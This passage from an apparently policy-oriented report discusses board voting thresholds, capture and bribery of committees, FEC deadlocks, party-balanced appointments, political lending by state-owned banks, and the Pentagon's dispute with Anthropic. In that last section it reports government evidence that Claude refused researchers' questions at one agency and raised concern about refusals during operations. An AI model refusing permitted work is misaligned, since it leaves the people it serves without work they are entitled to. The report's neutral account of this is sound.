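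These ratios depend on how trustworthy the trustees are. If each had a 0.4 probability of serving the captor, the ratios would fall to 1.5, 3.4 and 7.6, and high thresholds would make sense for many more decisions. The calculation also assumes that honest trustees all vote the same way. If two honest trustees favour what the captor wants, the captor needs only three more votes under a five-of-seven rule.

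Independence matters even more. Suppose one person appoints all seven trustees, has a 20% chance of serving the captor, and in that case appoints only loyal followers. Either all seven trustees serve the captor or none does, so the captor has a 20% chance of being able to force or block any decision, whatever the threshold. Under unanimity, the chance of forced action is more than 15,000 times higher than with independent trustees, even though each trustee is just as likely to be captured.

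A second appointer restores some of the protection. Suppose the governing party picks four trustees and the opposition picks three, and each party independently has a 0.2 probability of serving the captor. If each party's trustees vote together, the board in effect has two members instead of seven. Under a four-of-seven rule, the captor needs only the governing party and can force action 20% of the time. Under five of seven, the captor needs both parties to force action and succeeds 4% of the time, but it can block action with either party, which raises the risk of blocking from 20% to 36%.

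Trustees appointed by different bodies can still face the same pressure, as Nvidia's directors may have. If a government can dictate all seven votes in one case out of 20, the chance of forced action is at least 5%, even if the vote must be unanimous.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines how the possibility of capture changes what an observer can infer from a vote. It studies a Talmudic rule that a court had to acquit a capital defendant if its judges voted unanimously to convict. A captured court returns a unanimous verdict whatever the truth, but honest judges often disagree, so a single dissent is evidence that the court was not captured.

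If honest trustees judge a model's safety correctly four times out of five, his formula implies that a six-to-one vote for release would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 1,024. A unanimous vote would multiply them by 16,384 if all seven trustees had certainly voted freely, but by only about five if there was a 5% chance that somebody had dictated every vote.

Dewan recommends the Talmudic rule only for cases in which a captor needs every vote and would find it hard to fake a convincing dissent. After 2015, Poland's governing party needed only a reliable majority on the Constitutional Tribunal, so it could tolerate dissenting judges. Against that threat, Dewan suggests fixed terms, supermajority confirmation, random assignment of judges and published reasons. A state-owned developer that decides by five votes out of seven would face the same threat, because a captor could leave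 two dissenters in place.

### Trading consent

Trustees whom no one has captured may still want something for their region, party or ministry. Theorists had predicted that legislators would share benefits among the smallest coalition able to win, because every extra member would take a share. But researchers found coalitions that included nearly every legislator. Weingast (1979) offers an explanation in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*.

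Suppose each of seven trustees wants a project that is worth 3 to their own region and costs 2, and the seven regions share all costs equally. If a random four-member coalition funds only its own projects, each trustee has a four-in-seven chance of getting a project and pays 8/7 either way, for an expected gain of 4/7. If the board funds all seven projects, each trustee gets 3, pays 2 and gains 1 for certain. Trustees who do not know whether they would be in the winning coalition will therefore prefer to fund all seven projects.

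The result depends on that uncertainty and on projects being worth more to the members than they cost them. The second condition is easy to meet when taxpayers elsewhere pay, because even a wasteful data centre then benefits the trustee whose region gets it. A higher threshold gives trustees another reason to include everyone, since a proposal needs more votes to pass. A unanimous vote may therefore reflect shared capture, or *lottizzazione*.

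Some vote trading is useful. Buchanan and Tullock defended it because it lets people give up something they care about less for something they care about more. A trustee might support a colleague's budget request in return for a vote for stricter safety tests. Vote trading is most dangerous when it harms people who have no seat on the board.

### Bribing a committee for pennies

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes control a committee at almost no cost by paying a different amount for decisive votes than for other votes. Bribing seven trustees therefore might not cost more than bribing one.

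Dal Bó's 2004 working paper illustrates this with three neighbours who own a green area together. A builder wants to buy it for a very low price and build houses on it, which would make all three worse off. The sale needs two votes. The builder offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive.

If the other two both vote no or both vote yes, the third cannot change the result and gains a penny by voting yes. If they split, a yes vote is decisive and the builder covers the third's loss. Voting yes is therefore best in every case. All three do, so no single vote is decisive and the builder gets the land for three pennies in bribes.

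Unless a committee requires unanimity, a captor who wants a proposal approved can avoid compensating every member in full, whatever the committee's size. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the captor has to compensate everyone in full. *A Capture Theory of Committees* accordingly recommends enough members, each with a decisive vote, to make capture too expensive. That advice suits committees whose captors want action, but a captor who wants to block a decision under unanimity has to buy only one member.

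The penny bribe also requires strong assumptions. The builder must be able to see how everyone voted. The neighbours must trust the offer, be unable to make binding deals among themselves, and care about the outcome but not about how they themselves vote. With a secret ballot, the builder can pay only for the result and has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full.

Dal Bó favours secret votes unless members face strong pressure from well-informed people who will punish a bad vote, in which case public votes can work better. Few outsiders could judge a trustee's vote on a classified military model, so his argument would favour a secret ballot there, even though secrecy would make trustees less accountable.

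If a fraction *f* of the committee refuses all bribes, a threshold of 1 − *f* also prevents the penny bribe. For example, if two of seven trustees are incorruptible, a five-vote rule makes each of the other five decisive. If only one is incorruptible, the other six could all accept the bribe under the same rule and none would be decisive, so the designer needs a good estimate of how many trustees are incorruptible.

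Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly to switch to unanimity before the main vote. Members facing the penny bribe would vote for the switch, and the bribe would fail. If any one member could order the switch, buying a harmful decision would be much harder, but every member could veto any proposal.

The builder can only offer rewards, but a government can also make threats. A successful threat takes few resources because the government never has to carry it out. Dal Bó's model may therefore understate how easily a government could control a developer's board.

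### When unanimity worsens judgement

A stricter voting rule can lead even honest trustees to make worse decisions. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that requiring a unanimous verdict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. Their reasoning also applies to trustees who each have imperfect evidence about whether a model is safe.

Under unanimity, a trustee's vote affects the outcome only if the other six vote for release. A trustee with doubts may reason that six colleagues must have seen reassuring evidence, and vote yes anyway. But if the colleagues reason the same way, their votes are a weaker sign of reassuring evidence than the trustee assumes.

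Suppose seven trustees must agree unanimously to release a model, and they want to release it only if they are at least 90% sure it is safe. Each trustee's evidence is right 80% of the time, and safe and unsafe models are equally common. If all seven voted according to their evidence, they would release only 0.001% of unsafe models. But in equilibrium, where they all use the same strategy and nobody gains by changing it, trustees with evidence that a model is unsafe still vote to release it about 35% of the time. The board then releases 0.6% of unsafe models and rejects 62% of safe ones.

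Under a five-of-seven rule, the same trustees do best by voting according to their evidence. They release 0.5% of unsafe models and reject 14.8% of safe ones. This looser rule releases slightly fewer unsafe models than the stricter one and rejects far fewer safe ones.

Laboratory evidence supports part of this theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' final decisions fit the theory less well.

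*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) defends unanimity when jurors can talk before voting and a split jury can end in a mistrial. Trustees can usually discuss a decision and vote again later, so these assumptions probably suit them better. But discussion helps only if people share what they know, and a trustee protecting a region or party may not. According to *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen also doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as much as people had thought.

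### Different thresholds to start and to stop

Supermajorities can also help a board keep its promises. *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó, 2006) studies governments that need to commit to a policy but also need to adjust it when circumstances change. A central bank, for example, may promise low inflation and then be tempted to break that promise to boost the economy. A supermajority rule makes the existing policy harder to abandon, but enough members can still vote to change it after a big enough shock.

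A developer with seven trustees might similarly promise outside testing before every release and require five votes to make an exception. If a rival launched a better model, four trustees might want to skip the tests, but they would be one vote short. If the developer's own new model were urgently needed to stop a cyberattack on hospitals, a fifth trustee would probably agree to an exception.

This works only if trustees differ in how easily they give in to temptation. Seven identical trustees would all change their minds at once, so no threshold would stop them. *Committees as substitutes for commitment*, which models a committee with changing default policies, also finds that differences in members' preferences are crucial.

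The same rule can also protect a dangerous model from withdrawal. In the seven-trustee example, if withdrawal takes five votes, a captor needs three trustees to block it and has them 14.8% of the time. If withdrawal takes three votes, the captor needs five trustees to block it and has them only 0.5% of the time, but there is a 14.8% chance that it can force a needless withdrawal. Three votes is the best threshold if leaving a dangerous model in service does between four and 64 times as much harm as withdrawing a safe one.

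When release takes five of the seven votes, three trustees can block it, the same number needed to withdraw a model. A model therefore stays in service only as long as at least five trustees support keeping it there. These thresholds also keep the board from going back and forth, because if five trustees favour release, only two can oppose it. If release took four votes and withdrawal took three, a board split four to three could release a model one day and withdraw it the next.

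A high threshold for starting a project makes most sense when the decision is irreversible and waiting would bring better information. But *The option to wait in collective decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) finds that individual voters may become less cautious in an early vote under a supermajority rule. One likely reason is that waiting is less attractive to a member who doubts that the project will get enough votes later. This may offset some of the caution that a high threshold adds.

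To limit the use of pauses to extract concessions, drafters could let three trustees halt a training run for 30 days but require four votes to extend the halt. The right threshold also depends on what is being stopped. Pausing a training run mainly causes delay and expense, but suddenly withdrawing a model that helps run a power grid could endanger people, so drafters might require more votes to withdraw it or require a tested replacement first.

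## The voting record of party-balanced commissions

More than half of the US government's multimember agencies have a party-balance rule, according to *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018). Most of these rules let one party hold a bare majority, such as three of five seats, so that party can win an ordinary vote without help. The Sanders commission would probably work the same way, with one party holding four of seven seats. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces civil campaign-finance law, is a rare exception because its commissioners need votes from outside their own party. Researchers and advocates have counted how often they fail to get them.

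### Three seats and four votes

*Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the rules of the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The President nominates six commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. Four must agree before the FEC can open an investigation, approve an enforcement action, issue a rule, give a candidate a formal advisory opinion or defend itself in court. A party with the maximum three seats therefore still needs one more vote to take any of these actions, while a party with three seats on a five-member commission can usually decide alone.

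Because the law fixes the threshold as a number and not as a share, each vacancy makes agreement harder.

| Commissioners in office | Share who must agree | Commissioners needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 3 |
| 5 | 80% | 2 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 or fewer | No decision possible | None |

Drafters could avoid this by requiring votes from two thirds of the members in office. But then a party could gain control by emptying the other party's seats. If three Republicans and one Democrat remained, the three Republicans would be enough to meet the two-thirds requirement.

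### How often the commissioners split

Published deadlock rates vary with what is counted. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who resigned in 2017, looked at enforcement cases. According to the Brennan Center, a law institute critical of the FEC's inaction, she found that commissioners deadlocked on at least one alleged violation in 4.2% of cases in 2006 and 37.5% in 2016. Her office also gave a figure of 30% for 2016. Public Citizen, a group that lobbies for stricter campaign-finance rules, looked at votes on enforcement matters and found that more than 20% deadlocked in 2013. The Congressional Research Service found a similar share for 2014.

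Counting by case rather than by vote can greatly change the deadlock rate. Suppose the commission takes five votes in each of ten cases, and four of the cases each contain one split vote. The deadlock rate is 40% by case but only 8% by vote. Including 50 unanimous votes on routine business lowers the rate by vote to 4%. Some tallies also treat votes of 3–2 and 3–1 as deadlocks, since they fall short of four votes.

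The FEC appears to have little internal disagreement when measured by dissents and concurrences. Feinstein and Hemel cite a count by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, who found four per commissioner at the FEC and 172 at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). One possible reason for the FEC's low count is that a failed motion leaves no agency decision to dissent from.

Whether deadlocks have become more common is a partisan dispute. Nine Republican former commissioners told Congress in a letter that they had not, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop. The Workshop counters with *Federal Election Commission Divided*, an academic study that measures conflict using more than 5,000 commission votes since 1990. Ravel's figures also point to a large increase, though Ravel is a participant in the dispute.

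Holman and Winchester's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* describes both a fall in the number of actions the commission takes and a problem with split votes. The fall makes trends in the deadlock rate harder to interpret. If the commission went from 500 votes a year to 200 but still split on 50 of them, its deadlock rate would rise from 10% to 25% even though the number of split votes had not changed.

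### When nobody gets four votes

The FEC does not investigate a complaint when its commissioners split three–three. The Workshop describes a consistent pattern in high-profile cases, in which the agency's lawyers recommend an investigation, Republican commissioners oppose it and the commission dismisses the case. Candidates get no answer when the commission splits on an advisory opinion, and a split on a new rule leaves the old one in force. The Brennan Center noted that the FEC had not adapted its rules to super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums, more than nine years after the Supreme Court opened the way for them in *Citizens United* (2010).

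Garrett adds that campaign lawyers disagree about what a deadlock means for the next campaign. Some believe it leaves the question open. Others take it as an opportunity to test the limits of the law, because the commission found no violation. Campaign practice can therefore change without four commissioners voting to change it.

This default favours whichever side wants less enforcement. Ravel and another former commissioner, Trevor Potter, complained to congressional leaders that Republican commissioners "largely refuse to enforce the law against anybody, Democrat or Republican." If they are right, many deadlocks come mainly from three commissioners' narrow view of the law rather than from a wish to protect political allies, and the default lets that view prevail as if the three had a majority. A developer's board would have the same bias if its statutes began with permissive release rules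 and required cross-party votes to tighten them.

### The defence of deadlock

The FEC's defenders say it should be hard to start a case. The agency polices the parties' own candidates and donors, so a party that could open investigations alone could harass its opponents before an election. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* (2009) says Congress designed the structure to guard against partisan enforcement. The nine Republican former commissioners blamed complaints about deadlock on "regulatory activists who haven't gotten their way."

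The four-vote rule stops one party from prosecuting the other alone. It is harder to tell whether most of the cases that deadlock stops are partisan. A partisan motive seems less likely where the agency's own lawyers recommended an investigation, though career lawyers at an enforcement agency may lean towards enforcement.

Vote counts cannot show whether a three–three split stopped a vendetta or protected a lawbreaker. They also omit cases that nobody brought. Feinstein and Hemel point out that workers and unions may bring more ambitious cases to the national labour board when they expect a liberal majority there. Similarly, people may stop filing the kinds of FEC complaints that usually split the commission. The deadlock rate would then fall without any improvement in enforcement.

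Unanimous votes are also hard to interpret, because they could reflect shared capture, such as an understanding that neither side will pursue the other's donors.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

In January 2025 the Republican Sean Cooksey resigned from the Federal Election Commission to work for Vice President Vance, and President Trump dismissed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who called her removal illegal. Another Republican, Allen Dickerson, left on 30 April, leaving the commission without a quorum from 1 May. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, left in October, and only two Democrats remained.

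The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, for six to nine months each time. *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (2026) called the current gap the longest in the agency's history. Staff still publish campaign accounts, answer questions and accept complaints, but the commission cannot resolve the complaints.

In the 12 months before the quorum lapsed, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), it had resolved none since, and its backlog had grown from 154 cases to 307 in a year. Members of both parties wrote to the agency but got no ruling. One Republican asked whether she could spend campaign funds on childcare while she voted, and two other members, one from each party, asked for help keeping AI chatbots from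 misinforming voters. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now campaigns for stricter enforcement, told CBS News that the standstill had led to "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see."

The two remaining Democrats cannot use the vacancies to take control of the commission. An internal rule, Directive 10, lets a depleted commission approve some administrative business, but a motion fails if all the votes for it come from one party. The loss of quorum stopped the commission's enforcement work, but the Justice Department, which does not need cross-party consent, can still bring criminal cases under the same campaign-finance law.

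Gordon and Svoboda (2026) note in *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* that Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the commission on 11 February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee held no hearing until November and approved them on a party-line vote on 1 December. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the full Senate had not yet voted by the next day. By then nearly a third of the commission's backlog was approaching the five-year limit for bringing a case, so some alleged violators may escape enforcement.

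Ten Republican former commissioners urged the Senate to confirm Trump's FEC nominees before Democrats take control in January. In a letter described in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026), they defended the four-vote rule but conceded that it protects against partisan control "only when the Commission has a bipartisan quorum." Confirmation would bring the FEC back to exactly four members, two from each party. Any one of them could then block a decision, or end the quorum again by resigning.

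The FEC's rules let commissioners stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives, as Broussard did when her term ended in 2023. This keeps seats filled when nominations are slow, but not when commissioners resign or are dismissed. People who have no vote on the commission can therefore leave it unable to act, even if the departures are not coordinated.

### Who sits in the opposition's seats

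A party-balance rule does little if Presidents can fill the other party's seats with allies. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that they did this. President Nixon, for example, appointed to the FCC a Democrat who had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

Feinstein and Hemel tested the suspicion on appointments to 23 agencies from 1979 to 2014. They estimated each appointee's ideology from political donations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). Of the 722 appointees, 578 had donated enough to be scored, and 216 of those came from outside the President's party. The researchers then compared the average scores of each President's own-party and cross-party appointees.

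| President | Gap between own-party and cross-party appointees |
|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80) | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 1.01 |
| Clinton | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 1.70 |
| Obama (2009–14) | 1.92 |

The gap more than doubled. Between 2000 and 2014, Presidents mostly filled the opposition party's seats with people who shared that party's views. Democrats appointed by Republican Presidents had almost the same views as Democrats appointed by Democratic Presidents, and the same was true of Republicans.

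Feinstein and Hemel think the main reason is that the parties sorted themselves by ideology. Carter could find plenty of moderate Republicans with relevant experience, while Obama had few to choose from. Feinstein and Hemel found less support for the idea that opposition senators constrain the President's choice of nominees. In November 2013 the Senate changed its rules so that a minority could no longer block nominees to these commissions. If opposition senators had been the main constraint, Obama's Republican appointees should then have become more liberal, but over the next year they were slightly more conservative.

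Donations are an imperfect guide to beliefs because an ambitious appointee might give money to look loyal. To check for this, Feinstein and Hemel followed donations by FCC commissioners for eight years before and after their appointment and found little change. Ho's study of FCC votes also found that most cross-party appointees were genuine. Neither result shows that mixed commissions make better decisions, and Feinstein and Hemel do not claim this.

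Appointing independents is another way around a cap. Steven Walther of the FEC called himself an independent, although Democrats had chosen him and he often voted with them. A President could in principle appoint a sympathetic independent alongside three members of his own party to get four votes. Feinstein and Hemel found only seven independents among the cross-party appointments they reviewed, and most had links to the opposition party.

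The clearest abuse of party-balance rules occurred at the Commission on Civil Rights, which was left out of the data because it cannot make binding decisions. At most four of its eight members may belong to one party. After two Republican members re-registered as independents, President George W. Bush appointed two more Republicans, bringing the number of current or recent Republicans to six. The Justice Department concluded that only the members' registration at the time of the new appointment mattered.

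### Seats that nobody fills

Feinstein and Hemel warned that a President could also tilt a commission by filling his own party's seats quickly and stalling on the others. They could not detect this in their data, because an empty seat has no donation record. They knew of no President who had exceeded a party cap, but a cap limits one party's seats without guaranteeing the other party any.

Since 2025 this has become the more important weakness. Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. The Senate then confirmed another Republican, Mark Meador, leaving the agency with three Republicans and no Democrats, according to Engadget's *Trump now has full control of the FTC*. By late November 2026, a single Republican ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and two ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), The Block's *CFTC nominees clear Senate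 Committee as prediction markets, staffing take center stage* (2026) reports. Both have five seats and a cap of three per party, and all of these line-ups comply.

Evenly divided bodies are vulnerable too. The Election Assistance Commission has four seats, with at most two per party. In July 2026, soon after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Trump dismissed its two Democrats and its last Republican resigned, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). Removing opponents can leave the President's party in charge of a commission where one party can decide alone, but it tends to paralyze an evenly divided one. That paralysis may suit a President who would rather have no regulator.

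Nominating one person from each party can still win wide support. Senate committees approved such pairs 23–0 for the CFTC and 24–0 for the SEC, and the SEC vote took place on the same day as the party-line vote on the FEC (The Block, *Senate panel advances Trump’s SEC nominees Johnson and Levine to full Senate*, 2026). When Republicans put forward a third Republican for the FCC without a Democratic partner, Democrats boycotted the committee vote. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, replied that the law limits a party to three seats but does not require pairs (TV Technology, *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*).

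However, pairing nominees does not guarantee agreement. In 2020 the Senate restored the FEC's quorum by confirming one Democratic and two Republican nominees on the same day. The vote was 92–4 for the Democrat, Broussard, and 50–46 and 49–47 for the Republicans (Roll Call, *Senate confirms three to FEC, restoring a full slate*, 2020).

The statutes of a state-owned AI developer could require at least two members from outside the largest party for a quorum. This would prevent a government from leaving the opposition's seats empty and running the company through its own appointees. But opposition members could block decisions by resigning, and a government that preferred the outcome without a quorum could do the same by dismissing them. To limit both risks, the statutes could let the opposition's leaders name temporary replacements within days and specify which models stay in service and which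 training runs stop while the board has no quorum.

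## Measured political influence inside state-owned firms

Informal political pressure on a state-owned company is harder to measure than splits on the Federal Election Commission, which publishes its votes. A minister's phone call to the head of the company leaves no such record. Economists look for this deniable influence by comparing what a company did with what it would probably have done without political pressure. Much of their research concerns state-owned banks, which make thousands of similar decisions and often compete with private banks.

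### Detecting an order that nobody wrote down

Suppose lending at a state-owned bank grows by 6% in an ordinary year and 11% in an election year. An economic boom might explain the increase. But if private banks' lending grew by 8% in the ordinary year and 9% in the election year, a boom that affected all banks equally would explain only one of the state bank's five extra percentage points, and the other four would need a different explanation.

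Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It accounts for permanent differences between the two kinds of bank and for anything that affects both equally in an election year, but it cannot rule out a harmless cause that affects only state banks in election years. Researchers can also compare regions, or the periods before and after a change of government, as some have done to measure political bias in RAI's news.

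Political lending is easy to hide because outsiders know little about a borrower's prospects, and a bad loan may cost nothing until it falls due. An AI developer's decisions can be just as hard to interpret. If it refuses a customer access to a model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it did so because of a security concern or as a political favour to a competitor.

### Cheaper loans in party strongholds

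State-owned banks held 58% of Italian bank assets in 1995. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, compared the interest rates that 85 state-owned and private banks charged on credit lines between 1991 and 1995. If a firm borrowed from both kinds of bank, she compared its two rates. Otherwise she matched it with a firm of similar size, industry, region and risk. State-owned banks charged 0.44 percentage points less on average.

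State-owned banks gave larger discounts to big firms than to small ones, and they gave discounts to firms that had unused credit at private banks and so hardly needed a state bank to rescue them. Both patterns count against a social purpose for the discount, although it was largest in the poor south, which would fit such a purpose.

Sapienza also looked for political influence more directly. She used newspapers to identify the chairperson's party at 36 state-owned banks, then checked whether each bank charged less in provinces where that party won more votes.

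| Comparison | Reduction in interest rate | Yearly saving on a €1 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned bank instead of private bank | 44 basis points | €4,400 |
| Party stronger by one standard deviation, all 36 banks | 2 basis points | €200 |
| The same, national banks only | 3.5 basis points | €350 |
| Same national bank, party's strongest province instead of its weakest | 12.5 basis points | €1,250 |

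The last row compares loans that banks linked to the Christian Democrats, the largest party, made in Avellino, where the party won 52% of the vote, with loans the same banks made in Bolzano, where it won 7%. Because each bank is compared with itself, general differences between banks cannot explain the result.

The political effect is small. Sapienza could not see how individual borrowers voted or whether they knew anyone in the party. She also did not have data on all of the banks' loans, so she could not rule out that the banks pursued social goals as well. Christian Democrats chaired 29 of the 36 banks at some point, so the result is less informative about the smaller parties.

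Still, Sapienza's study is relevant to proposals that would divide appointments among parties. Until 1993 a committee called the CICR chose the banks' leaders. Sapienza describes it as a parliamentary commission that reflected the parties' strength, although its Italian name means "interministerial committee". The chairpersons in her sample came from five parties, but banks still favoured their own party's strongholds. Each party had its own banks, and Sapienza describes no rule that let one party veto what another party's bank did. This looks like *lottizzazione* applied to banks, and it differs from a design in which several parties must agree on the leadership of a single company.

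### More lending in election years

Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, looked for political influence by tracking up to ten of the largest banks in each of 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. He counted a bank as state-owned if the government controlled at least 20% of it. In the 19 emerging markets, state-owned banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks, by about 11% of a state-owned bank's total loans.

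In Dinç's main estimate, more than half of the gap arose because private banks slowed their lending in election years, so state-owned banks may have been making up for private banks' caution. But when he used other measures of the economy, the private slowdown shrank while the gap stayed about the same size. He also found no sign that private banks caught up after elections, as they might have if they had been waiting for the result.

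The headline figure makes the finding look more secure than it is. In two of the three alternative samples Dinç tried, the effect was smaller and could plausibly have been due to chance. He had no data on individual loans, so he could not tell whether the money went to political supporters.

Dinç found no election effect in the 17 developed economies, and he did not find that measures of institutional quality explained the difference. He suggests that his test may have been too weak, because many state-owned banks in rich countries belong to local governments and may respond to local elections. His study does not show that rich countries are immune to political influence, and Sapienza found such influence in Italy.

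Akin and Ozsoy (2023) have since examined shorter periods. They report that state-owned banks differ in liquidity creation around election quarters. Liquidity creation broadly means funding long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at short notice.

### Jobs for allied governors

Cheap loans can also influence what private companies do. Carvalho's *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks* studies Brazil's national development bank, BNDES, which helped finance projects that made up about 30% of the country's manufacturing investment. The president chose the bank's chief executive and board and could dismiss them at will.

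Carvalho examined employment between 1995 and 2005 at about 1,500 manufacturing firms with more than 500 workers on average. He compared states whose governors were allied with the president to other states, before and after governors ran for re-election. He also compared industries the government had listed as priorities for BNDES loans to other industries.

Large firms in priority industries expanded their workforces by 6.6% to 10% in allied states before re-election races. Most of the growth came between one and two years before the vote. Carvalho found no significant effect among smaller firms, in non-priority industries, or where the governor had won the previous election comfortably. BNDES lending to projects in the allied states with close races rose by 27% over four years.

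The firms later grew less in other states, so the loans seem to have moved jobs more than they created them. Carvalho estimates that the shift involved 133,000 to 201,000 jobs, or at least 18% of all the jobs these firms created, a much larger effect than a few basis points on a loan.

The main weakness is that Carvalho could not follow loans to individual firms, so he infers from state totals that the firms that expanded also received the extra credit. He found that taxes, trade policy and government contracts could not explain the hiring, but he concedes that politicians may have used some other favour that he did not measure.

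Other research is more favourable to BNDES. *What Have We Learned About the Brazilian Development Bank?* (Barboza, Pessoa and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 70 papers and found that the bank's loans generally increased investment, employment and exports, especially at smaller firms. Two of the four authors worked at the bank. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied a large expansion of lending by Brazil's state-owned commercial banks. The expansion increased employment and led private banks to cut their rates, but it also raised defaults.

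These findings are compatible with Carvalho's, because a bank can create useful jobs overall and still direct some of them to the president's allies. Similarly, a state-owned AI developer could build excellent models while doing favours for the governing party.

### What consent rights would have covered

Consent rights usually apply to a few large, recorded decisions. A bank's board can unanimously approve its annual lending plan without knowing that borrowers in Avellino pay less than borrowers in Bolzano. Politicians can influence such details through the people they appoint, who may know what their patrons want without an explicit order. Politicians can also offer credit or government contracts to companies that cooperate and threaten those that do not.

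Consent rights over appointments might prevent some of this, but only if their holders have time to use them. The Italian committee made 131 appointments in three meetings in 1992, 72 of them on a single day, which left too little time to examine the candidates properly.

The three studies establish that politicians can influence state-owned firms through ordinary business decisions, but not whether requiring the opposition's consent to appoint the firms' leaders would have reduced that influence. Brazil's president could replace the head of BNDES without anyone's agreement, and as far as the studies show, most of the other banks had no supermajority charter either.

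Answering that question would require comparing similar state-owned firms with and without such a rule, ideally before and after a change in their charters. None of the three studies does this. The rule could reduce political influence or entrench it. A chief executive who needs opposition votes for reappointment has a reason to refuse the governing party's requests. But Tsebelis's work on veto players suggests that a divided board may be unable to reverse a chief executive's private favours.

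Evidence from Turkey suggests that political influence may also move from one channel to another. Economic Research Forum's *Elections and economic cycles* (2020) reports no political cycles in local government budgets since the AKP came to power in the early 2000s, but state-owned banks' corporate lending followed different cycles in provinces with different political affiliations. This does not prove that politicians turned to the banks because budgets were harder to use, but an auditor who checked only the budgets could have missed the political pattern in bank lending.

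### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Like Nvidia, Anthropic has faced pressure from a government that had no votes in the company. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

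On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026) quotes him accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and saying that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The administration argued that Anthropic was trying to make military policy in place of the government and the American people.

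Anthropic answered the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that the exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

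The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal court in California struck down one of them. The court also found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling.

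The appeals court held that the second law did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during active operations could cost lives. The objection is consistent with Anthropic's claim that no mission was affected, but it makes the Pentagon's worry easier to understand.

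Hegseth made his demand in public and signed a formal decision that judges could review, so this influence was not deniable. The pressure also failed to make Anthropic give up the exceptions. A company that gave in quietly would have left much less evidence, so court cases are a poor guide to how often such pressure works.

As at Nvidia, a supermajority rule would not have removed the pressure, because every board member would have felt it. But if such terms of use came from a state-owned developer with some trustees representing the legislature or the opposition, the government could not object that a private company was overruling elected officials. The restrictions would then have a stronger democratic justification than Anthropic could offer.

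### Which records would help

Drafters could require a developer to log its contacts with officials, publish any directions from ministers and record how board members vote. In related guidelines on state-owned enterprises, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, recommends that governments set objectives openly and stay out of management. The guidelines set a standard of good practice but do not measure how well it works, and none of the three bank studies tested a disclosure rule, so the case for these remedies rests on indirect evidence.

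The Anthropic dispute offers some support for published directions. In his post, Hegseth threatened all of the company's business with military contractors, but according to Amodei, the formal letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The law behind the letter was narrow, and the written decision gave Anthropic something specific to challenge.

The same dispute shows a weakness in procedural safeguards. The Pentagon skipped steps the law required before it could exclude a supplier. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court treated this as harmless error, a mistake that did not justify overturning the decision. Drafters could avoid this problem by making any unpublished direction to a state-owned developer legally void. Directions that involve real military secrets could go to a legislative committee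 instead.

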